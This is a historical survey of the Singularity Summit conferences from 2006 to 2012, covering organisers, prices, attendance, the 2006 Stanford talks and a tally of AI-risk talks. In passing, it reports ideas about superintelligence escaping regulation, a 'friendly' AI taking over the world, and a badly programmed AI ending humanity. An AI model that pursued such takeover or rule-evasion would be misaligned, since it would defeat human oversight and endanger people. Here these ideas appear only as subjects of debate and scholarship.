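# The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

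## What were the Singularity Summits?

The Singularity Summit was a public conference about artificial intelligence and other technologies that might transform human life. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity (from here on, the Institute), ran it once a year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. In December 2012 the Institute sold the conference and its own name to Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation, and since early 2013 it has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The Summit's talk lists are still online at MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and the speakers included futurists, AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers, investors, a quiz champion and a few declared sceptics. A typical year had about 25 speakers over two days.

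### The idea in the name

The technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared turning point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, transforms human life. More exact definitions vary, and the publicity for the first Summit alone contained two. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), the press release that the Institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, sent to a mailing list, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The public listing by michaelroyames (2006), a user of the events calendar Upcoming, instead described an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future become unreliable, reached once somebody builds strong AI (roughly, a machine that thinks as well as a person) or enhances human intelligence. Kurzweil's definition concerns how fast things change, while the listing's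 concerns how far ahead anyone can predict. The two don't fit together well, since Kurzweil readily forecast what civilisation would be like in the 2040s.

A few other terms recur in the talks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. AI systems in 2006 could rank web pages or drive a car across a desert, but no single system could do both and then learn to keep accounts. Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build AGI by recording a particular brain in enough detail to run it as software. Enthusiasts call this uploading.

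AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report on the second Summit for the magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2007) presented an exaggerated version of this worry, in which a superhuman AI either keeps people as pets or turns the whole Earth, people included, into material for computing. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for the alternative, an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. An AI could be polite without being Friendly in this sense, because its goals could still end badly for everyone.

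Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to exceed human biological limits, whether by living much longer or thinking better. It overlaps with concern about AI risk but is distinct from it, and the Summits drew on it from the start. The Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen had set up in 2004, co-sponsored the 2006 event.

### The Institute and its two famous friends

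Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up AI. He then came to think that a machine smarter than its makers might endanger them, and by 2005, when the Institute set up in Silicon Valley, it was working on that danger. Its main goal, according to the 2006 press release, was "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI". Yudkowsky was a research fellow and the Institute's theorist, but did not manage it.

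The Singularity Institute remained tiny even after six Summits. Its summary of 2011 listed seven staff and an annual payroll of about $350,000 (Singularity Institute, 2011).

*The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), Tyler Emerson's invitation to the second summit, gives a reason why the small organization he led as executive director took on a large public conference. Emerson argued that only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues and that people had a limited time to influence how advanced AI turned out, so the discussion had to spread.

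Kurzweil brought an audience. He had invented a flatbed scanner, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had sold very well. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Peter Thiel brought money and a standing in business. He had co-founded PayPal, was the first investor in Facebook, and ran Clarium Capital, a hedge fund in San Francisco. Myers (2009) reported in the *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence* that Thiel had given the Institute more than $100,000 by the autumn of 2009.

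### Who founded the Summits, and who ran them

Accounts of who founded the Summit disagree. In 2007 Emerson took the credit himself, saying "I have created the summit". The official announcement a year later, which Klein (2008) posted to another mailing list as *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders. By July 2012 Emerson was no longer listed. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), a notice on Kurzweil's own website, named Kurzweil, Thiel and the Institute, and MIRI names the same three today. Another version lists Yudkowsky instead of the Institute. The press release in which Singularity University (2012) announced its purchase of the Summit is inconsistent, naming the Institute as founder in the opening sentence and only Kurzweil and Thiel near the end.

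Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches the study of minds and computers, was the formal host of the 2006 summit. The six co-sponsors included the Institute, Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Kurzweil gave the keynote. Thiel moderated with Emerson, who was also the Institute's press contact, and Yudkowsky is listed only as a speaker. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called the Institute "the principal driving force behind the event".

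Most likely, Emerson organised the first Summit on the Institute's behalf, and Thiel and Kurzweil contributed money, publicity and their names. All three could be called founders. The account that names only Kurzweil and Thiel as founders is the weakest, because it leaves out the people who did the work and comes from the Summit's buyer, an organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded and was then chancellor of.

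The organizers of the later Summits are easier to identify. Emerson chaired the 2007 Summit and held the title of curator in 2008. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's new president, was the contact on its July press release (Singularity Institute, 2009) and ran the Summits of 2009, 2010 and 2011. He left soon after the 2011 Summit to help start a medical company. Amy Willey, one of the seven staff, and Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, then took over the conference and prepared only the 2012 Summit before the sale.

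### Dates, prices and attendance

The Stanford Summit was free to anyone who reserved a seat. For 2007 Emerson charged $50, which covered two days of talks, two lunches and a reception. He wrote in his invitation that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and within two years the Summit did cost that much. The increase seems to have come in 2008, when Yudkowsky warned in his blog post *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) that registration "costs actual money this year". He presumably meant much more than $50, since the previous Summit had not been free either, but neither his post nor the announcement that Klein forwarded included a price.

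A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009, according to Myers. A notice from the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a group concerned with technological dangers, listed the 2010 price as $485 until the start of July, $585 until August and $685 after that. Students got $100 off, and everyone got another $100 off for each friend they recruited who paid full price, so a student who recruited four by the end of June could attend for free. The full price in the weeks before the 2011 Summit was $585. *$100 off for Less Wrong* (Helm, 2011) offered a discount code to readers of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. One reader replied that even $485 was too much to persuade his family, and that a seemingly similar conference charged $65.

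Attendance is harder to establish because the figures are of different kinds: the size of a room, a reporter's estimate, and a promoter's forecast. For 2006, the figure is the room's capacity, which michaelroyames put at about 1,800 seats. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) reported two days beforehand that the event was full and had a waiting list. This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of turnout, since reservations were free and people could skip the event without losing money.

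The two estimates of attendance in 2007 are far apart, and reported ticket sales favor the higher one. Bailey, a journalist, wrote of "600 or so" people. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put the number at about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets represented. Stephen Omohundro was a speaker and sat on the Institute's advisory board, so his estimate may be less impartial than Bailey's. But a commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, who seems to have known the accounts, wrote that ticket sales for 2007 came to $50,000, which is 1,000 tickets at $50 each. The sum is obviously rounded, and some buyers will have stayed at home or come for only one day.

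The attendance figure for 2008 is the most reliable of the seven. The organisers had capped registration at 500, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* recorded a sell-out of 500. For 2009, Myers reported more than 800. The 2010 figure comes from an audience member's blog post, *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010), which reported six hundred people in the room and described it as "almost at capacity" at seven in the evening. The Lifeboat Foundation's notice had promised a ballroom with 1,100 seats, so either the hotel put out fewer chairs or the blogger underestimated the attendance.

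The available figures for 2011 and 2012 are forecasts of over 700 people, in a September 2011 press release, and over 800, in the Kurzweil Library's July 2012 notice. MIRI's statement that the event "regularly attracts over 800" people is therefore generous. It fits 2009, probably 2007 and possibly 2006, but it cannot be true of 2008, when the organisers sold only 500 places. A safer estimate is 500 to 1,000 people in a normal year.

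Most of the Summits also had a theme. The 2010 theme was improving human intelligence, which Vassar called "the other route to the Singularity" in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010). The 2011 programme centred on Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave the place and speakers for the final Summit, but no theme or price.

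| Date | City and venue | Length | Theme | Admission | Attendance | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford, Memorial Auditorium | 1 day | No formal theme | Free | No count; about 1,800 seats | Yudkowsky for date, venue and price; michaelroyames for seats |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | 2 days | Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity | $50 | Estimates of about 600 and about 1,000 | Emerson for date, venue, theme and price; Bailey for 600; Omohundro for 1,000 |
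| 25 October 2008 | San Jose, Montgomery Theater | 1 day | Opportunity, Risk, Leadership | Paid; amount not announced with the programme | 500, sold out | Klein for date, venue and theme; *Singularity Summit 2008* for the charge; The Daily Grail for attendance |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | 2 days | Thinking About Thinking | $498 | More than 800 | Singularity Institute for date, venue and theme; Myers for price and attendance |
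| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco, Hyatt Regency | 2 days | Intelligence augmentation | $485 to $685 | Estimate of about 600; 1,100 seats | Lifeboat Foundation for date, venue, price and seats; *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* for theme; *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* for 600 |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York, 92nd Street Y | 2 days | IBM's Watson | $585, or $350 for one day | Over 700 (forecast) | Helm and the comments under his post |
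| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco, Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium | 2 days | None in the newsletter | None in the newsletter | Over 800 (forecast) | MIRI for date and venue; The Kurzweil Library for attendance |

Australian spin-offs took place in Melbourne in 2010, 2011 and 2012, with speakers such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. The count of seven summits does not include them.

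## What was said at the first Summit at Stanford in 2006?

Eleven people gave talks at the first Summit, on Saturday 13 May 2006. Emerson had announced in Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) that it would run from nine to five. Kurzweil spoke first and gave a follow-up at the end. The titles below come from *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index on LessWrong that seems to follow the running order. The questions are shortened from the press release Yudkowsky circulated a month before the event.

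| Speaker | Talk | Question announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? | Will the change be gradual or rapid, and how will humans stay in control? |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario | How likely are networks of superminds to eclipse or absorb us within decades? |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks | Will superintelligence help to reduce existential risks? |
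| Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars | How does AI compare with human skill after the recent robot race? |
| Cory Doctorow, novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? | Will technology serve us or control us? |
| K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology | Will nanosystems help to build more complex ones, in a feedback loop? |
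| Max More, futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? | Will emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with cognitive ability? |
| Christine Peterson, Foresight Nanotech Institute | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity | How can humanity and the biosphere get through safely? |
| John Smart, Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change | None |
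| Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion | How can we shape the intelligence explosion to benefit humanity? |
| Bill McKibben, environmental writer | Being good enough | None |

### Stanford's part in it

Todd Davies, associate director of the Symbolic Systems Program, opened the day with Emerson and Thiel. In the press release, he took no position on the singularity. He said some people "work to hasten its arrival" while others think it unlikely or even dangerous, and he promised a public discussion among a range of thinkers. The biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the San Francisco design studio MINE also supported the event.

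After the Fight Aging! blogger described the Institute as the main force behind the summit, Emerson sent in a correction, published at Fight Aging!, saying that this was only "partially accurate". He said it was a Stanford event and the Institute was one of the co-sponsors. Other people involved gave him more credit than he claimed. Christine Peterson, in *Reserve now for summit with Drexler Kurzweil Hofstadter Thiel Jurvetson etc moi*, congratulated him in advance for putting it together, and Kurzweil's publicist wrote on the day of the summit that Emerson had led the effort with Kurzweil. Stanford seems to have provided a hall, a web address and its reputation.

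The blogger nemorathwald, who helped with a science fiction convention, was thrilled by the line-up but took the Summit for an academic conference where specialists could work in peace (*The Singularity Summit*, 2006). In fact, anybody could reserve a seat. The Summit's website had a section called "What others have said", with famous names such as Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. None of the nine people nemorathwald listed from that section spoke in 2006, though three of them (Jamais Cascio, Ben Goertzel and Vernor Vinge) spoke at the next two Summits.

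### Kurzweil against Hofstadter

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. A hard takeoff might take days or weeks, which would leave people little chance to correct a mistake, while a soft takeoff would take years. Kurzweil expected AI to pass the Turing test in 2029 and intelligence to grow vastly in the 2040s, which would be a soft takeoff.

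Bloggers in the hall mostly wrote down Kurzweil's nearer forecasts. According to the live reports in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, he said that a $1,000 personal computer should match the power of the human brain by 2020, and that by the late 2020s artificial blood would let people sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also predicted that within 15 years medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year. In 2021, when those 15 years ended, life expectancy in the United States was falling during the COVID-19 pandemic.

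Hofstadter spoke next. He had won a Pulitzer prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and self-reference, and had already organised symposia at Stanford on machine intelligence. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist on the programme, recorded in steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. He also objected to the "knee" that Kurzweil finds in exponential growth, where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage in every period, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

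Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) attributes to Hofstadter the related objection that technology could just as well follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, as bacterial growth does when food runs out. This is awkward for Kurzweil because it's hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve that it will flatten.

Kurzweil had an answer to people who accepted his general picture but thought his timetable too short. Dick Lepre, who wrote about macroeconomics and attended the Summit, retold it on Daily Kos, warning that he might have the numbers slightly wrong. Scientists expected to need 15 years to read the human genome. Halfway through they had finished 1% of it, and they did the other 99% in the next five years. The arithmetic works because getting from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. Kurzweil was right that slow early progress is poor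 evidence of a late finish. But the genome is finite, and the example can't show that growth will continue in a field whose limits nobody knows.

Hofstadter also complained about the quality of the discussion. In Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger who had attended thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed far more rigorous treatment. Hofstadter was ruder in an interview with the magazine *American Scientist*. He called the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*. He said both men were clever, which made the good parts hard to separate from the bad. He also complained that nobody seemed to be asking "Is this good?", only how to go faster.

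That description doesn't fit the Stanford programme, where at least four speakers took up some version of his question, though it may have been fair to futurists in general. Hofstadter's own doubts about AI did not last. A LessWrong post about his 2023 interview is titled *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on catastrophe

Bostrom's talk is the easiest to reconstruct, because a volunteer project transcribed it and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published the text as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He began by sorting risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person, and how probable they are. Car theft, for example, affects one person, who recovers. He put existential risks at the far corner of his diagram, since they would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth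 or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Wars and epidemics have killed millions, but even the worst were "mere ripples" by this standard, because humanity recovered.

Bostrom then cited estimates of the risk from the philosopher John Leslie (30% over the next 500 years) and the astronomer Martin Rees (50% over the next hundred), and gave his own of 25%. He admitted that all of these were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. The agreement between the estimates is therefore weak evidence. But his case didn't depend on it, because he thought even a 1% or 2% chance of losing the whole future would deserve serious attention.

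Bostrom gave a better argument for worrying about human activity rather than nature. Humans have survived asteroids, earthquakes and other natural hazards for more than 100,000 years, so one of these is unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. Humans have no such record of surviving technologies that nobody has built yet.

He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, for instance in a war with nanotechnological weapons or because somebody has programmed a superintelligence badly.
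- A "crunch" leaves people alive but unable ever to develop further, perhaps because they have used up their resources or because a misguided world government has stopped technology.
- In a "shriek", some advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible. His examples included a flawed superintelligence and a single uploaded person who enhances himself and takes over.
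- A "whimper" is a slow loss of everything people value, through a series of changes that each seem attractive at the time.

AI appears in two of the four categories, and Bostrom connected one of them, the bang, to Kurzweil's topic. He said that disaster from a badly programmed superintelligence is easier to picture if takeoff is rapid, but that it could also happen in a softer takeoff. That one sentence was the most direct reply to another talk in the transcript. If Bostrom is right, a soft takeoff isn't enough to make people safe, because the machines can still end up with the wrong goals.

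Bostrom's talk was less about AI than its title suggests, as he told the audience at the start. Superintelligence was one item in a long list of risks that included supervolcanoes and hostile aliens. He did not answer the question announced for his talk, which was whether superintelligence might help reduce the other risks.

Bostrom spent his last few minutes on why people neglect existential risk. In one experiment, researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The number of birds made almost no difference, an effect psychologists call scope neglect. Bostrom suggested that the philanthropists in the hall bear it in mind, as even a tiny reduction in existential risk might do more good than anything else they could fund. His main finding about what they should fund was that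 "we don't really know". He proposed more research on method and on particular risks, and he named Friendly AI research as one possibility among several.

Yudkowsky concentrated on AI. As summarised in Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he began with a mistake people make about the scale of intelligence. They usually picture a line from a dim person to a brilliant one. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, from the simplest animals to humans, on which all of humanity occupies a short stretch near one end. He argued that we underrate intelligence because we spend our time with other humans and rarely compare ourselves with lizards or mice. On the longer line, there is no obvious reason for machines to stop just past the cleverest human.

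The next step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion". A sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to be smarter, which would make it better at redesigning itself, and the cycle would repeat. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with access to its own source code. Such an explosion "could reshape the universe more than all human actions up to this point", and he said that the present generation had a duty to shape it.

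However, progress in this loop slows down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find and the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability. Good's argument shows that an intelligence explosion is possible, but showing that it is likely would require a further argument about the size of the gains.

### Cars and nanosystems

Thrun had led the Stanford team that won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles with a $2 million prize from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Lepre's account on Daily Kos has most of the details. The cars had to cover about 132 miles of dirt road in the Mojave desert, and the teams got the course only two hours before the start. Thrun said his team loaded the map in 30 seconds and drank beer for the rest of the time. In the previous race, no vehicle had completed a tenth of the course. He noted that three other teams had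 finished close behind Stanford, and called the result a victory for the field rather than for one institution. He advised Palo Alto residents to watch out, since the next race, in November 2007, would take place on city streets under California's driving laws.

Thrun said very little about the singularity. The Science and Reason blogger took him to be offering his car, Stanley, as the state of the art in AI, and found that useful. The talk could have supported Hofstadter or Kurzweil, and Thrun left the audience to decide which. A car that follows a desert road is a long way from a machine that rewrites itself, but a field that goes from near-total failure to several finishers in one year is moving quickly.

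Drexler also described a feedback loop, but in manufacturing. A productive nanosystem is a set of molecular machines that can make things to a precise design, and the products could include better nanosystems. His announced question was whether this would drive accelerating change. By then, the vagueness of the word "nanotechnology" annoyed him. He once remarked that making cigarette smoke would qualify by the usual criteria, according to a post that linked to his Summit talk (Not So Obvious, 2006). Attendees disagreed about him. Apart from Kurzweil, the three speakers Lepre listed as having impressed him were Drexler, Thrun and Smart. The Science and Reason blogger thought Drexler looked very bored and noticed that he didn't come back after lunch.

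### Wisdom, copyright and "enough"

Max More wanted to know whether wisdom would grow along with intelligence. He had worried about this for some time. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), he traced his interest in transhumanism to seeing how limited people are in wisdom and emotional development. The question bears on AI risk because anyone who expects very intelligent machines to be automatically wise would see no need for Friendly AI.

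Peterson was mildly hopeful. Her abstract proposed that people could already identify some conditions for a good outcome, and some reasons to think that success was "not implausible". She also contributed a funny line to the publicity, that a long-term forecast may be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but "if it doesn't sound like science fiction, it's definitely wrong". This is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two forecasts that both sound like science fiction.

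Doctorow was worried about law. He had announced his subtitle two days earlier on Boing Boing as "How the copyright wars threaten technological progress", and he asked whether technology would serve us or control us. He saw the threat as coming from people with an interest in restricting what everybody else's machines could do. This was a present-day dispute, and he could have given much the same talk at a conference unrelated to superintelligence. In Boing Boing (2007) he praised the speakers and called Hofstadter his hero, but he was less respectful towards the Singularity itself, passing on the writer Ken MacLeod's name for it, "The Rapture of the Nerds".

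McKibben, the day's main opponent of new technology, objected to the goal itself. The organisers had arranged for him to speak from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. He aimed his talk at "the immortalitists", and said that people should try to live instead of trying to live forever. He reported that people were less happy than 50 years earlier, and accused the enthusiasts of always answering that more is better.

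One live blogger quoted in the roundup at Fight Aging! thought this shallow. He replied that people can pursue a good life and a longer one at the same time, and that the futurists he knew cared about both. He added that McKibben had mistaken correlation for causation. The last criticism is fair, since many things besides technology changed in those 50 years, but McKibben's figures, if correct, still count against the assumption that a richer and more capable society will be happier.

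Kurzweil spoke last. In one of his remarks in the roundup, he said that communities hold people together and that he would like more time to take part in them. This reads like an answer to McKibben, but he may equally have said it in the morning, before McKibben had spoken. Either way, the two men were arguing about the same thing, unlike most pairs of speakers that day.

Future Memes' *Seminal Singularity and AGI Events* (2006) made a similar complaint about both the Summit and a workshop on AGI held in Maryland a week later. It named two key challenges: theorists were reluctant to act, and individuals thought in a "siloed" way, with hardly any collaboration and no shared terms, particularly about the singularity. The Summit's organisers had tried to supply a shared definition in the printed programme, whose introduction made the singularity depend on superintelligence, an intellect far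 beyond the best human minds in practically every field. That definition suits Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but Kurzweil's concerned the pace of change, and Drexler's feedback loop did not require superintelligence.

### The audience

Kurzweil's publicist wrote on the day of the Summit that more than 1,800 seats were full, with another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The publicist may have rounded up, but at least the waiting list is consistent with what others reported beforehand.

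Enthusiasts in the hall were surprised by how many people did not share their mood. Lepre was "stunned by the reactionary attitude of many of the speakers and the audience". He wrote that many speakers feared Kurzweil's ideas would lead to disaster, and he attributed this to a dislike of technology that survived even in universities. He granted that the risks were not zero, but thought the rewards justified going ahead as long as the chance of disaster was minuscule. Bostrom disputed that it was. According to a post quoted in the Fight Aging! roundup, the largest applause also went to "those with the most reactionary views". Both writers wanted the technology soon and used "reactionary" for anyone who didn't. Still, their accounts agree, and neither had a reason to exaggerate the strength of the opposition.

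The Science and Reason blogger complained instead that he could see little "science" in the ideas. After two months of meaning to write about the Summit, he still couldn't think of much useful to say. He rated Kurzweil as perhaps the most rigorous speaker after Thrun. He had also hoped to hear something concrete about extending life in the near future, and said that even Kurzweil hadn't gone into it. Kurzweil had given a date for this, so the blogger presumably wanted reasons as well.

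### The line-up, and who was missing

A month before the event, Emerson argued in the comments at Fight Aging! with a sceptical reader, Kip Werking. Werking couldn't understand why people who feared the singularity worked so hard to bring it about, and he quoted the Institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the Institute now aimed to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if so, to create it. He said this meant hiring gifted researchers, which required "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy".

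A free event at Stanford was a sensible way to get the last three, and wanting them also explains the mixture of speakers. Kurzweil could fill a hall, Hofstadter and Thrun made the event respectable to academics, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky would tell a large audience about AI risk, whether or not people had come for it. The organisers also made room for disagreement by putting a sceptic directly after the keynote and inviting an outright opponent. But Kurzweil spoke twice, including last, and only Bostrom and Yudkowsky are known to have made catastrophe from AI a main theme.

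Before the Summit, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that no speaker was going to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. In his open letter of 10 May, *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked readers to let someone make the case, even if they disagreed with it. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear and chemical weapons, and a public movement comparable to environmentalism to give the rules some force.

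Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology but, as far as Hibbard knew, not machine intelligence. Kurzweil favoured regulating both fields but was pessimistic about regulating AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way round the rules of a lesser one. He took comfort in the idea that AI would be so deeply embedded in our bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". This did not reassure Hibbard, since some people's values have caused others great misery. McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies, which Hibbard thought both harmful and politically impossible.

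Hibbard criticized Yudkowsky most sharply, accusing him of contempt for any regulation. He said the Institute intended to build the first AI, which would be friendly and would "take over the world before governments have time to react", and he thought this very unlikely to work. The part about taking over the world is Hibbard's interpretation, but Emerson's comments confirm that the Institute hoped to build Friendly AI itself if research showed that it could.

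Hibbard was right about Bostrom. In the transcript, Bostrom recommends research, new institutions and communities of scholars and policymakers, and surveillance for diseases and asteroids. He doesn't propose any rules for people who build AI. He even lists misguided world government among the existential risks, though he says this isn't an argument for or against international governance in general.

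One person who answered Hibbard's letter advised him to submit questions to the Summit, and he sent two messages. James Hughes, the bioethicist Hibbard had called the obvious choice of speaker, replied the same day. Hughes (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, strongly agreed that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation, and suggested Gary Marchant, a law professor in Arizona, as another possible speaker. Nobody filled that role at Stanford three days later. Hughes spoke at the 2007 Summit, where he also joined Peterson and Yudkowsky for a discussion with Kurzweil.

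## How did the programme change, and how much of it concerned AI risk?

The 2007 Summit had five talks about harm from advanced AI or how to prevent it, including Hughes's, more than any other Summit. There were none in 2008 and only one a year from 2010 to 2012, when other talks covered subjects such as regeneration in mice, quiz-playing computers and the history of violence.

These numbers come from counting the talks in the two published lists, MIRI's and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. Only MIRI's list covers 2012.

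### Counting the talks

Each talk is counted under one main subject, based on its title and, where available, an abstract or an attendee's report. Panels, debates and on-stage interviews have their own column, while welcomes and Kurzweil's 2006 closing remarks are excluded. "Other" is large because it includes psychology, scientific method, forecasting, non-AI computing and general talks about the singularity.

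| Year | Talks | AI risk | Other AI | Neuroscience and brain emulation | Biology and longevity | Economics and society | Other | Panels and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2007 | 19 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2009 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
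| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 127 | 13 | 33 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 43 | 18 |

About one talk in ten was on AI risk. Seven of these 13 talks were given in the first two years, and the other six were among the 97 talks given from 2008 onwards.

The two lists differ in a few places. A 2007 talk on superstition and forgetfulness is attributed to the ethicist Wendell Wallach in the LessWrong list and to Sam Adams of IBM in MIRI's. MIRI is right, since Bailey heard Adams make that argument. Only MIRI's list includes 2010 talks by Yudkowsky and José Cordeiro. The table includes Ned Seeman's 2009 talk on building structures out of DNA, which is missing from both lists but appears in the programme on Andy Ross's page and in notes by the science blogger Khan (2009), both titled *Singularity Summit 2009*. In both lists, no 2008 title mentions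 AI risk and there is no talk by Yudkowsky that year. The danger could still have come up in the 2008 debate between Kurzweil and the science writer John Horgan, or in the interview with Vinge.

A title does not always show whether a talk concerned AI risk. *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007) does not reveal its subject, but Hughes wrote in his abstract that machine minds greater than ours are very likely within fifty years and that people must take steps to keep them from threatening everyone else. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and a major supporter of the Institute, called his 2012 talk "Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics", so it is classified under "other", but he began by saying he would focus on hard takeoff.

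Three of the talks counted as AI risk from 2007 on are doubtful cases. Charles Harper's "dilemma of power" (2007) applies to any powerful technology. Yudkowsky's 2009 talk was largely about psychology, and David Hanson's in 2010 was about robots with characters, although it had "Friendly A.I." in the title. Five others could reasonably be added: both of Tallinn's talks, Ben Goertzel's on "beneficial" AGI (2009), David Chalmers's on keeping an AI inside a simulation (2009) and Stuart Armstrong's on predicting AI (2012). Depending on these choices, between 8 and 16 of the 116 talks after the first Summit were on AI risk. 2007 has the largest share even on the highest count. A few other classifications are also guesses. Thiel's "Back to the Future" (2011) is under "other" because the title gives no subject, and Peter Norvig's "Channeling the Flood of Data" (2012) could be about AI or just computing.

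### From AI to a bit of everything

In 2007, 12 of the 19 talks were about AI, and several speakers were trying to build AGI themselves. In 2008, only 3 of the 13 talks were about AI. The others covered personal genomics, Intel's chips, prizes for inventors and unemployment caused by robots.

The 2009 Summit was the biggest, with 27 talks. Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene gave consecutive talks on whole brain emulation. Several people discussed forecasting, including Kurzweil (twice) and Bela Nagy, who compared methods of predicting technological progress. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal unsympathetic to the enterprise, skipped the first talks of the second day because they seemed "pretty peripheral to the Singularity".

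Biology caught up with AI in 2010, with five talks each. Ellen Heber-Katz described a mouse that regenerates tissue, and Lance Becker spoke about the boundary between life and death. Even Goertzel, who had talked about building AGI at the three previous Summits, gave a talk called "AI Against Aging". In 2011 four talks dealt with Watson or its *Jeopardy!* match, and the economist Tyler Cowen argued, contrary to the conference's theme of accelerating change, that growth had stagnated.

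Psychology was prominent in 2012. Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had studied errors of judgement, opened the second day with a live *Q&A* (2012). Temple Grandin explained how people's ways of thinking differ. Julia Galef, president of the Center for Applied Rationality, which had just separated from the Singularity Institute, spoke on rationality. She proposed training people to pursue their own interests instead of those of their genes, according to the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

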